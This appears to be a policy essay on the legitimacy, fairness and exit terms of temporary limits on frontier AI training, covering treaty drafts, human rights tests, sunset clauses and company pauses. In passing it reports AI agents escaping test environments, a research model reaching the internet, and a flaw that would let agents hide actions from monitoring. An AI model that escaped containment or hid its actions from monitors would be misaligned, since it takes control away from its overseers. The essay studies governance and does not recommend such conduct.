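Nobody knows how likely the harm is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. A critic can object that these are guesses, and that a guess about a large enough harm would justify almost any restriction. The paper replies that governments strictly regulate nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from the failure rates of its parts, and nobody can do that for a superintelligent system. The more a restriction burdens people, the more its defenders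 should rely on evidence that others can examine, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

Urgency is the premise most open to abuse, because any government can say that it must act before it can prove its case. The treaty's drafters give two reasons for thinking that waiting would remove the option of a restriction. Chips spread to more owners every year, and once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control its use as well as training. Critics can reply that registering chips now would preserve the option without limiting anyone. This is right if the danger is many years away, but if it arrives before the inspection tools do, registration alone will not prevent it. Forecasters disagree widely about when the danger will arrive. A government that claims urgency can at least say publicly what evidence would change its mind.

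Necessity is harder to show for an unverified limit than for other rules, since a measure that does not work cannot be necessary. In the earlier example of a training cap, one state's restraint made the outcome worse when its rival secretly exceeded the cap. The defender's best reply is that partial compliance can still help, because a slowdown by the leading companies would slow the frontier, and their rivals too if those rivals learn from them. So the defender has to show that the restriction does more good than harm at a realistic level of compliance, which is a much higher standard than showing that it would work if everybody obeyed. The defender also has to show that milder measures would not be enough. For example, delaying the release of finished models would not have prevented the July escape.

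Legislatures have standing to regulate companies in their own countries, and governments can bind themselves by treaty, but no institution has a general right to make rules about technology for the whole world. Carlsmith points out that a national aviation regulator can certify planes without building any, so the power to stop a project stays separate from control of the product. The United States and China have no neutral third party to take that role, and whoever decided which projects could continue might also end up controlling the results.

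Defenders of a restriction can answer that the companies have no standing either, since they expose everyone to a risk that nobody outside them has accepted. This is a serious complaint, but it does not give any particular body the right to stop them. If a man stores explosives in his cellar, his neighbours may object, and may act in an emergency, but they do not gain the authority of the police.

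The same limit can burden some parties much more than others. A cap on training barely affects a firm that only sells AI services, but it does serious harm to one with a half-trained model. Among states, it preserves the lead of whichever has the best models when it begins. Governments can promise to compensate the losers later, but the losers can't verify that promise any better than they can verify compliance with the cap.

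Reviewers would also have little to go on. If no disaster happens, the limit may have worked, or there may have been no danger, or a cheater may not have finished yet. They could still examine what the limit costs, whether milder rules have become available, and what researchers have learned about the danger. (Whether their findings can end the restriction depends on its exit rules, which are a separate problem.)

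### Why obey if others may not?

A government may accept all six premises and still ask why it should bear a burden that a rival may be secretly avoiding. Rawls called this the *assurance problem*, the difficulty of assuring each party to an agreement that the others are complying. An agreement can fail for this reason even when nobody wants to cheat, as with the two states and the cap in the opening example.

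Carlsmith's race to build superintelligence, in which the risk of extinction was 50 per cent if your country won, 60 per cent if your rival did and 10 per cent if neither rushed, shows how much assurance a party needs. Suppose that a country that rushes always gets there first, and that your country cares only about avoiding extinction. Let *q* be the chance that your rival holds back. Holding back is safer than rushing when

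10*q* + 60(1 − *q*) < 50,

which means when *q* is above 0.2. Your country should then hold back even if it thinks that its rival will probably cheat.

Now suppose your country also cares about who leads afterwards. Say surviving is worth 100 under its own leadership, 70 if neither country dominates and 40 under its rival's leadership, and extinction is worth nothing. Rushing is worth 50 on average, and holding back is worth 63*q* + 16(1 − *q*), so your country now needs a *q* of at least 0.72 to justify holding back. These values are invented, but the change is large. It comes entirely from how your country feels about its rival, so more evidence about the technology would not reduce it.

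Doubt about whether others are complying also weakens the moral duty to comply, though it does not weaken every duty that bears on AI. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that one kind of obligation rests on fairness, since people who benefit from others' restraint owe them similar restraint. A party owes nothing on this ground to others who are not restraining themselves, and its obligation is weak if it cannot tell whether they are.

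A second duty does not depend on what others do. A driver may not speed past a school just because other drivers do. Likewise, a rival's cheating does not justify a training run that might kill people in countries that have no part in the race. Going ahead is justified only if it makes those people safer, as it would in Carlsmith's example if it lowered the risk from 60 to 50 per cent. Most developers think they are the careful ones, so they should have to persuade someone else that going ahead would make those people safer.

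Reciprocity allows a party to protect itself in several ways without cheating. It may insist that the first burdens be small and equal, and that larger ones follow only as others do their share. It may keep chips in reserve if it declares them. If it has good evidence of a violation, it may openly suspend a comparable part of its own compliance. But the mere possibility that others are cheating does not permit it to cheat in secret. If it did, nobody would have to keep an unverified agreement, and the parties would be right to suspect each other.

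Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. The rule suits disarmament treaties, where one party's cheating endangers all the others. But it requires an actual breach, which parties to an unverified limit can seldom prove. They should therefore agree beforehand what evidence short of proof would justify each response.

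### What human rights law demands of emergency measures

Governments have often claimed that a danger left them no time for normal rules, and human rights lawyers have developed tests for such claims. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and China has signed but not ratified it. Article 4 of the treaty lets a state suspend some of its obligations during an officially declared emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Some rights, including freedom of thought, cannot be suspended.

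The *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (UN Economic and Social Council, 1985), drafted by a group of international lawyers in 1984, set out what these conditions mean in practice. They do not bind states, but health authorities and lawyers have used them to judge measures such as quarantines. Under the principles, the state must justify the restriction, choose the least restrictive means that will work, and end the restriction as soon as the emergency allows. The legislature must review it promptly and periodically, and people must be able to challenge it.

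A cap on training runs hardly engages the Covenant, which protects individuals rather than companies and contains no right to property. Limits on research engage it because Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. Monitoring researchers' jobs or messages also engages it, because this affects their privacy.

The hardest condition to apply to AI is that each emergency measure must respond to a present or imminent danger. A government may not act merely on "an apprehension of potential danger". Superintelligence does not exist, so a critic can say that a restriction fails this condition. Defenders might reply that if the danger becomes plain only when it is too late to stop, the condition rules out the restriction during the only period when it would help. They would instead ask whether this is the last good chance to act.

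The reply has some force, but the condition exists because governments invent distant threats. A government that relaxes it should accept stricter limits elsewhere, such as a shorter term and reviewers it did not appoint. It may also not need Article 4. The Covenant permits ordinary legal limits on publication where they are necessary to protect national security, public health or other people's rights, and the Siracusa Principles forbid suspending rights in an emergency where ordinary limits would be enough. A narrow law against publishing certain training methods would have to be clear, proportionate and open to challenge, but the government would not have to prove an emergency.

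### The hard case: a council of two

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would strain these standards more than any other plan discussed here. Its council, at first only the United States and China, could amend the treaty by itself, and each member would hold a veto. Other parties could only recommend amendments. The drafters comment that revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but their text requires only the council's consensus.

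The treaty would also restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. This covers research on better general training methods, training spread across many sites, and faster AI chips. The technical staff would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

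If a state had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence, it could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes.

| What the Siracusa Principles require | What MIRI's draft provides |
|---|---|
| A present or imminent danger | A danger whose timing the drafters say nobody knows |
| The least restrictive means that will work | Exceptions for medicine, robotics and other specific uses, but bans on teaching and publishing |
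| The state bears the burden of proof | The treaty presumes that an unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence |
| Prompt and regular independent review | A conference of all parties every three years, while the council keeps the power to amend |
| A remedy for people affected | Researchers can ask staff to clarify or change a category, but the draft gives them no independent appeal |
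| An end as soon as the danger allows | Unlimited duration |

The draft does badly against the principles, partly because it is a permanent treaty and they are mainly for temporary emergencies. Its presumption about unauthorised runs is a more serious fault. If a company misreported an ordinary project, the treaty might treat it as an attempt to build superintelligence, which is also the ground for using force.

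MIRI's drafters say they are "not excited" about the research ban but regard it as necessary because better training methods would otherwise gradually make the cap ineffective. If training efficiency triples each year, as they assume, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years. That is below the level at which the treaty requires any approval, and 16 H100 chips could do the training in about three days. To keep a cap effective without a research ban, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider wrong even if it were possible.

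This argument is good under the least-restrictive-means test if the cap has to last for decades, but much weaker if the cap is shorter. Over three years, the same trend reduces the required computation by a factor of about 27, and governments could respond by lowering the cap from 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^22, which is still within the range that the treaty monitors. A sudden breakthrough could upset this calculation, as the drafters warn, but anyone proposing a three-year restriction would still have to show separately that it needed a research ban.

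They also answer the charge that the treaty would help authoritarian governments. Without the treaty, they expect that a private company will probably build superintelligence and that between one and ten people will control it. They compare the treaty's monitoring with what governments already do, such as inspecting nuclear plants and restricting nuclear research, and estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. They would limit the council to two members at first because no agreement works without the United States and China, and a small council can act quickly. The council could admit other states with power over AI development. They argue that states already use force against dangerous programmes, and that open rules make it rarer and more restrained. Under those rules, force is a last resort, the attacker has to state its aims and when it will stop, and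 nobody may annex territory.

### Compared with what?

Almost every international body would fail an ideal standard of legitimacy. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a more usable one. They argued that the consent of states is not enough, because many governments do not represent their people, and that global democracy should not be required, because nobody knows how to create it.

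Under their standard, democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. It must not violate basic human rights or persistently depart from its own procedures or aims. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed. It should also release enough reliable information for outsiders to judge whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals. An institution can meet this standard without being just or ideally effective.

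MIRI's drafters defend the treaty mainly by comparing it with a race that they think has a substantial chance of killing everyone. If they are right, a council of two is far better than a race, but a wider council is also possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled their inspections, has a council of 41 members, and a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of them vote to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, a single council member can stop one. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so its rule is largely untried, but most states were willing to join a convention with a large council and that rule. The drafters therefore have to show that two vetoes are safer than a wider council, as well as safer than a race.

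Consent is a larger difficulty. States could choose whether to join, but those that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and accept that it could still become a target. Continued membership would therefore be weak evidence that a state still approves. The terms would also bind weak states more than the two states that could most easily refuse to comply.

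The research ban could also prevent outsiders from judging the council. A critic who thought the cap much too strict might need to train models near it or study the forbidden methods to prove it. The treaty's staff could authorise some of this work, including safety evaluations, but they would then be choosing who could test their own judgment. Licensing independent critics under strict security would be better, though more people would then know the dangerous methods.

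Force against states outside the treaty is the hardest part to justify. Members can promise one another not to retaliate, but they cannot waive the rights of a state that never joined. The drafters appeal to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training an AI model is not obviously one. They also cite earlier strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025, but the fact that states have carried out such strikes does not show that they had the right to.

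The attackers would also rarely be sure that a site was breaking the limit. Suppose that one suspicious site in 50 really breaks it, and that the evidence against a site is ten times as likely to appear if the site is guilty as if it is innocent. A site with that evidence against it would have about a 17 per cent chance of being guilty, so about five in six strikes would hit innocent sites. Independent inspectors could improve these odds before anyone fired, if the state admitted them. But under the draft, only the council reviews strikes, and the attacker may hold a veto there. Requiring the UN Security Council's approval would give a strike a firmer legal basis, but it would take longer and add three more vetoes.

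### Those who wait and those with no vote

Even a wise delay would leave some people worse off. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom, which found that, for people now alive, only a fairly short slowdown would be worthwhile, perhaps a few years at most. In Bostrom's analysis, even a very high initial risk from AI would justify a longer slowdown only if the risk kept falling fast enough during the delay. Carlsmith objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe.

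A delay can also benefit people on average while harming some of them. Suppose that a year's delay cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. A healthy child gains a lot, but a patient with a 30 per cent chance of dying that year loses if superintelligence would have produced a cure in time. Her loss does not entitle her to a veto, since nearly every public rule leaves someone worse off, but it does oblige those who impose the delay to reduce that loss where they can. MIRI's draft would allow AI for drug discovery and diagnosis to continue, though Carlsmith suspects that such specialised systems will replace less of the lost benefit than their advocates hope.

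States without frontier AI have mixed interests. A race exposes them to a risk that they did not choose and cannot stop, so many of them might gain more from a restriction than the two countries that would have to slow down. But under MIRI's draft they would open their data centres to inspection, give up the chance to develop advanced AI, and have no vote on when the limits change. A government that expected AI to make it rich might reasonably think that the leaders had stopped others from following them.

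These states received a similar promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. More than half a century later, the nuclear powers still have their weapons, and the other members complain about this at most of the treaty's reviews. An AI agreement would be fairer if it gave these states something at the start, such as computing time, access to medical results or seats on the council, instead of promising them a share in superintelligence later.

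### The easier case at home

A temporary pause on training by Act of Congress, like the first of AI Futures Project's domestic rules, would satisfy both standards much better. Congress has authority over American companies, the companies could challenge the law in court, and voters could replace the legislators who passed it. The government's own auditors could check compliance, so no company would have to trust its American competitors to comply. But rivals abroad might continue training, and the pause would protect nobody if they caught up. If ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead is right, a pause of a few months is much easier to defend than one of several years.

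A president could impose the same pause by emergency order within days, and some people expect a frightened president to do so. The order would lack much of what gives the law its authority, and only 11 per cent of voters in the Fox News poll wanted the president to oversee AI. Under the Siracusa Principles, a state should set its emergency procedures before an emergency. Congress could do that now by deciding what a president may restrict if AI becomes an immediate danger, what evidence the president must publish, and how soon legislators must vote on continuing the order.

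## What makes a temporary restriction end?

Congress could pass a law that lets a president pause AI training in an emergency and requires legislators to vote on continuing the pause after a few months. The law would also have to state whether the pause lapses or continues if they never hold the vote. Supporters would have to win every vote to keep a pause that lapses by default, while opponents would have to win one vote to end a pause that continues by default.

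A temporary restriction can end on a fixed date, when a stated condition is met, or when a named body decides to end it. A *sunset clause* ends it unless legislators renew it. Most restrictions combine several of these.

### The cost of each default

Suppose that a danger lasts ten years and that the restriction against it must be renewed every year, with a 90 per cent chance each time. If two governments must both agree, each votes yes about 95 per cent of the time. If the votes are independent, the restriction survives all ten renewals with probability 0.9^10, or 0.35. On average it is in force for 5.9 of the ten years.

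Suppose that a restriction continues until all five parties to it agree to lift it. Once the danger has passed, each party independently has an 80 per cent chance of being willing to lift it in any given year. All five would then agree in about one year out of three.

| Default | Typical error | Average length of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ends unless renewed each year | Lapses during the danger | 4.1 years |
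| Continues until two parties agree to end it | Outlives the danger | 0.6 years |
| Continues until five parties agree | Outlives the danger | 2.1 years |
| Continues until ten parties agree | Outlives the danger | 8.3 years |

With five parties, the sunset clause is better only if a needless year of restriction does more than twice as much harm as a year of unprotected danger. With ten parties, it is better if the needless year does at least half as much harm. If one party profits from the restriction and will never agree to end it, the values in the last three rows have no upper limit.

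The example assumes that each vote is a fresh decision, but real renewals can become a routine that nobody examines, or fail suddenly after an election.

### How four kinds of temporary rule fared

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared the experiments might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer viruses. The pause would last until researchers had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and the group asked for an international meeting early the next year. At that meeting, at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, most participants agreed that the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health replaced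 the pause with guidelines in June 1976.

No breach of this pause has come to light. It ended on time because it covered a few experiments, a meeting was already planned, and the people it restricted badly wanted to resume and had to design the safeguards that would let them. The same people judged whether the safeguards were enough. They seem to have been right, since the feared epidemics never came and the institutes relaxed the rules from 1978, but the procedure would have looked much the same if they had been wrong.

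The moratorium on commercial whaling, by contrast, is still in force. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, and promised to assess the whale stocks and consider other limits by 1990 at the latest. In 1994 the commission accepted its scientists' method for calculating safe catches, but refused to use it until members agreed on inspections. Talks about those inspections had stalled by 2007. In this report's terms, the members had a validated rule but no agreed verification.

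Lifting the moratorium on commercial whaling takes a three-quarters majority of the International Whaling Commission. In 2006 a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed by only 33 votes to 32, so the moratorium stayed in place. Norway hunts under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. Supporters of the moratorium can defend the demand for inspectors by pointing out that Soviet fleets had once falsified their catch reports on a huge scale. But by then many members opposed killing whales at all, and no evidence about stocks would have satisfied them.

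The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date of 31 December 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The other two covered orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones. Congress kept extending these two, along with a related power from 2004. In 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used the business-records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which many legislators hadn't understood when they voted for renewal. The powers lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored them a day later without the bulk collection. They expired in March 2020 when the two chambers could not agree on another extension.

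The sunset clause eventually forced a reform, but only after legislators learned from a leak what they were renewing. A vote on an AI restriction would have the same weakness if legislators could not find out who was complying.

Emergency laws in other democracies have also lasted. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was renewed and re-enacted until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. France extended the state of emergency it declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015 six times, then moved some of its powers into ordinary law. *Autocratization by Decree*, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's study of 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of that association must come from leaders who declared emergencies because they already meant to weaken democracy. These laws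 gave power to the governments that renewed them, whereas a cap on AI training would burden rich companies with good lobbyists, so it would be more likely to lapse.

### Raising the bar for each extension

*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, proposes a way to stop emergencies from becoming permanent. After a terrorist attack, the executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next extension, of two months, would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which every extension after the first needs 60 per cent.

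If three-quarters of legislators supported an emergency throughout, it would pass the votes at 50, 60 and 70 per cent and end at the fourth vote, after six or seven months. A government could extend the emergency only by persuading part of the opposition, which would ask for information in return. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency.

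His escalator is designed for a danger that fades, as it usually does after an attack. The danger from AI may instead grow during the restriction, because researchers keep finding better methods. Just over a fifth of the legislature could then end the restriction when it mattered most. Voting yearly instead of every two months would help. A rule that lowers the required majority again when an independent body certifies new evidence of danger would also help, though it would tempt supporters of the restriction to keep finding new evidence. The escalator has no use between two governments, since every joint decision already needs both to agree.

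### Exit terms in AI proposals

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay in place at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead.

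The conditions are sensible but hard to apply. The statement does not specify what share of scientists would amount to consensus, whether researchers employed by AI companies count, or which countries' publics must agree. It also requires both conditions to be met before the ban ends but does not require the ban to end once they are, so a government could accept that both had been met and keep the ban. Supporters could fix much of this by naming a survey, a threshold and a date for the first count. A deeper problem is that scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe while the ban stops them from studying anything close to it.

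MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, and its three-yearly reviews can only recommend changes to the council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the halt last as long as it takes to solve the critical problems of alignment, but it sets no test for whether they have been solved. The halt would therefore end when Washington and Beijing both agreed to end it, or when one of them left after giving twelve months' notice. By the arithmetic above, a council of two is the quickest to end a restriction that is no longer needed. Adding members would make the treaty easier to justify to everyone else but harder to end.

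The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons gave up the threat of letting it lapse, which had been their best means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. An AI treaty with a fixed first term would give weaker states similar leverage over the leading AI states, but the vote at the end of the term would be risky. Its members would do well to renew it for another fixed term rather than indefinitely.

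OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November 2026 that companies agree on common limits and not exceed them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify the first limit or when it would apply. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Unlike a date, such a milestone ties the end of a limit to progress in safety.

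Pachocki would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) objects that companies cut text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with errors totaling 690 units of surprise. If one company cuts the page into 1,000 pieces, its model averages 0.69 per piece, inside the range of 0.68 to 0.7 where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. If the other cuts it into 1,400, its model averages 0.49 and appears far beyond that range. Scoring the models per character would remove this distortion. Pachocki also meant to use other measurements, which he did not list.

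Amodei's proposed law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and would let the responsible agency extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If the agency did nothing, the company could proceed. An understaffed agency, or one whose head the companies had successfully lobbied, might let every wait expire.

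### The pauses that OpenAI began and ended

OpenAI has paused its own work more than once, and each time it alone decided when to resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published on 18 August 2026, reports a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI was still holding its largest planned run while it looked for more evidence that its models were aligned, but it did not specify how much evidence would be enough. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later account, *Path to Astra*.

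The September pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that OpenAI promised not to resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses later. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after stopping. OpenAI told the public on 23 October. The start date is unclear from outside, because it is 20 September by OpenAI's count, while Teknisk Ukeblad dated the decision to Friday of that week.

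OpenAI used the eleven-day pause in training to set teams of AI agents to break out of its test environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and the company fixed what they found. These tests and repairs are better evidence than a promise, and the pause may have been long enough for the repairs. On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full *safety cases*, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, as an aspiration.

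Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that it was ready to resume frontier training. On 22 October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed several vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

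Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI described the September pause as a competitive disadvantage and asked for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for longer but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt by 24 November.

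Anthropic will also decide for itself when its delay ends. The company moved the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile newsletter, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the actual one, and that Anthropic "decides what satisfied means". The newsletter also found the delay in the prospectus filed in October for Anthropic's share sale, and concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but investors cannot tell from the prospectus whether January is the right time to end it.

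### The worry about a jump at the end

Critics of pauses fear an *overhang*, in which chips and ideas accumulate while nobody can use them for training, and progress jumps when the pause ends.

Suppose that governments replace a cap of 10^26 FLOP with a complete three-year halt to frontier training. If factories keep selling chips and the largest cluster doubles in size each year, it will be eight times as large when the halt ends. If researchers keep halving the computation needed for a given result every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, each operation will achieve about 23 times as much. The first new model could then be equivalent to one trained with roughly 180 times as much computation as before the halt.

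Without the halt, developers would have reached the same point by the same date. The halt removes the models in between, whose failures would have warned people and given safety researchers something to study. That loss matters, but it is smaller than the word "jump" suggests, and the halt would also have given people three years to prepare.

The halt would probably slow both kinds of growth too. Companies would have less reason to buy chips for training, although customers would still want AI services. Researchers would learn less without large experiments. If both rates fell by half, the factor of 180 would drop to about 13. Anthropic's delay is a small example. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continues there, but the company has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from training and inference teams, to safety and similar work, and is moving more than 100 others.

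There is little historical evidence that a pause causes faster progress afterwards. The burst of Soviet nuclear tests in 1961 followed a pause, but it came from secret preparations to end that pause. Research with recombinant DNA grew quickly after 1976, but nobody can say whether it would have grown more slowly without the pause. There is better evidence that ideas accumulate in AI. Some models near the frontier already need only a few times the training computation that MIRI's draft treaty allows, and its drafters expect models trained at that limit to be more capable, perhaps much more capable, by the time a treaty takes effect.

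MIRI's draft would prevent the overhang by tracking chips and forbidding some research, which invites the usual objections to research bans. A less burdensome remedy is to end the halt gradually. In the example, returning to the old cap of 10^26 FLOP would be abrupt, because a run of that size would now achieve 23 times as much as before. The first new cap would have to be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to allow only what the old one allowed. Regulators could then double it every few months and test the models at each level before going further. The overhang is therefore a stronger argument against ending a halt abruptly than against having one, but a gradual ending works only if governments can still enforce the lower cap when everyone is impatient to resume.

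### Who should certify that the condition is met?

The companies know most about their models and have the strongest reasons to resume. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, and its new shareholders did not buy them to support a pause. But other people have reasons to keep the restriction. Officials may lose their jobs when it ends, developers who are behind may prefer a freeze, and some opponents of AI would reject any evidence of safety, just as some governments oppose whaling however large whale stocks are.

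The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei wants Congress to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. His law would also require risk reports, and thezvi asks who would audit them and who would decide whether they were good enough. A government agency would have more authority than a company's own staff, but its head would serve a president who might want the companies freed from the restriction, or might enjoy having power over them.

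It helps to have a technical panel report whether a published test has been passed, and elected legislators decide whether that is reason enough to resume. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did something like this when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months. In January 1977 it recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The board's members had no careers at stake in the outcome, and they could tell when an expert avoided a question without being biologists themselves.

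Even an impartial panel will sometimes be wrong, and the more reviews it holds, the more chances it has to lift the restriction by mistake. If a panel reviews the evidence every six months and has a 5 per cent chance each time of declaring an unsafe system safe, the chance of at least one such error in ten years is 64 per cent. Requiring two favourable reviews in a row reduces the ten-year chance of wrongly lifting the restriction to below 5 per cent, provided that the errors are independent. The errors would not be independent if the panel used the same tests twice, so a different team should carry out the second review with different tests.

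For a treaty, Washington and Beijing could each name half of the panel and draw the chair by lot from a list both had approved. They would also have to agree on what happens if the panel deadlocks. The restriction could continue for one more fixed term, during which the panel would publish its disagreement, and then end unless both governments voted to keep it. A government that wanted to resume the restricted work could still tell the panel members it named to block agreement, then wait for the term to run out, so the term should be long enough to discourage this.

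## Where do lessons from other reforms fail for AI?

A long fixed term stops a government from waiting for an AI restriction to run out, but the restriction may go out of date before the term ends. Governments that began earlier reforms with weak measures also had to choose how long each stage should last and in what order the stages should come. Nuclear arms control, the Paris climate agreement and the move from communist to market economies are the obvious comparisons, but each depended on a condition that AI may not meet.

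### What made gradual reform possible

An arms control treaty can stay in force for decades because the thing it limits stays the same. The International Atomic Energy Agency still treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Skilled designers can use less, but a chain reaction always needs a minimum amount of material. In contrast, the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability falls to about a third each year.

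The 2015 Paris Agreement needs time to work. Each government writes its own pledge to cut greenhouse gas emissions and replaces it every five years with one that is supposed to go further. Governments that fall short face no penalty. The negotiators accepted weak pledges at the start because they expected cheaper technology and public pressure to lead governments to strengthen them.

The pledges have tightened, but too slowly. Only 60 parties, under a third, had submitted their third round by the end of September 2025, according to Global Issues' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025). The UN Environment Programme found that year that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle", as PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) records. By October 2026 the programme had concluded that the world could no longer keep warming to 1.5°C without a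 substantial overshoot. Even the path with the lowest overshoot requires emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, whereas the pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent if governments kept them all, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Projected warming under the pledges rose to 2.6°C, partly because the United States had left the agreement, according to a report co-author quoted in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

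Defenders of the Paris Agreement can point to real gains. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels more slowly than experts predicted ten years ago, according to the UN summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) found that 89 per cent of the 64 governments with new pledges had set economy-wide targets, up from 81 per cent. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without the agreement. The worry for a staged AI plan is that governments could improve their pledges in every round and still miss the goal.

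After 1989, Eastern European governments had to choose whether to free prices, sell state companies and write new laws all at once or in steps. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models a government that does not know whether its reforms will succeed. It shows that a gradual package may be easier to start, and that a good sequence builds support for later steps. *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics* (Roland, 2001) explains the mechanism. Reformers begin with a popular step. If it works, voters want to continue, because the reforms depend on one another and stopping would lose what they have gained. If it fails, they turn back. This argument assumes that people can see the result of a step and undo it.

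The rival school wanted to make all the reforms quickly and irreversibly, fearing that whoever profited from a partial reform would block the rest. Roland points out that this fear fits badly with the school's belief that reforms work only together, since a partial reform that is unstable cannot also last. People object both that an AI limit without checks will collapse and that officials will settle for it and never build the checks. A single limit can hardly do both for long. Among the nuclear cases, the test moratorium collapsed but the 150-kiloton threshold survived unverified for 14 years, so the kind of limit in a first stage matters.

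### A cap that loosens by itself

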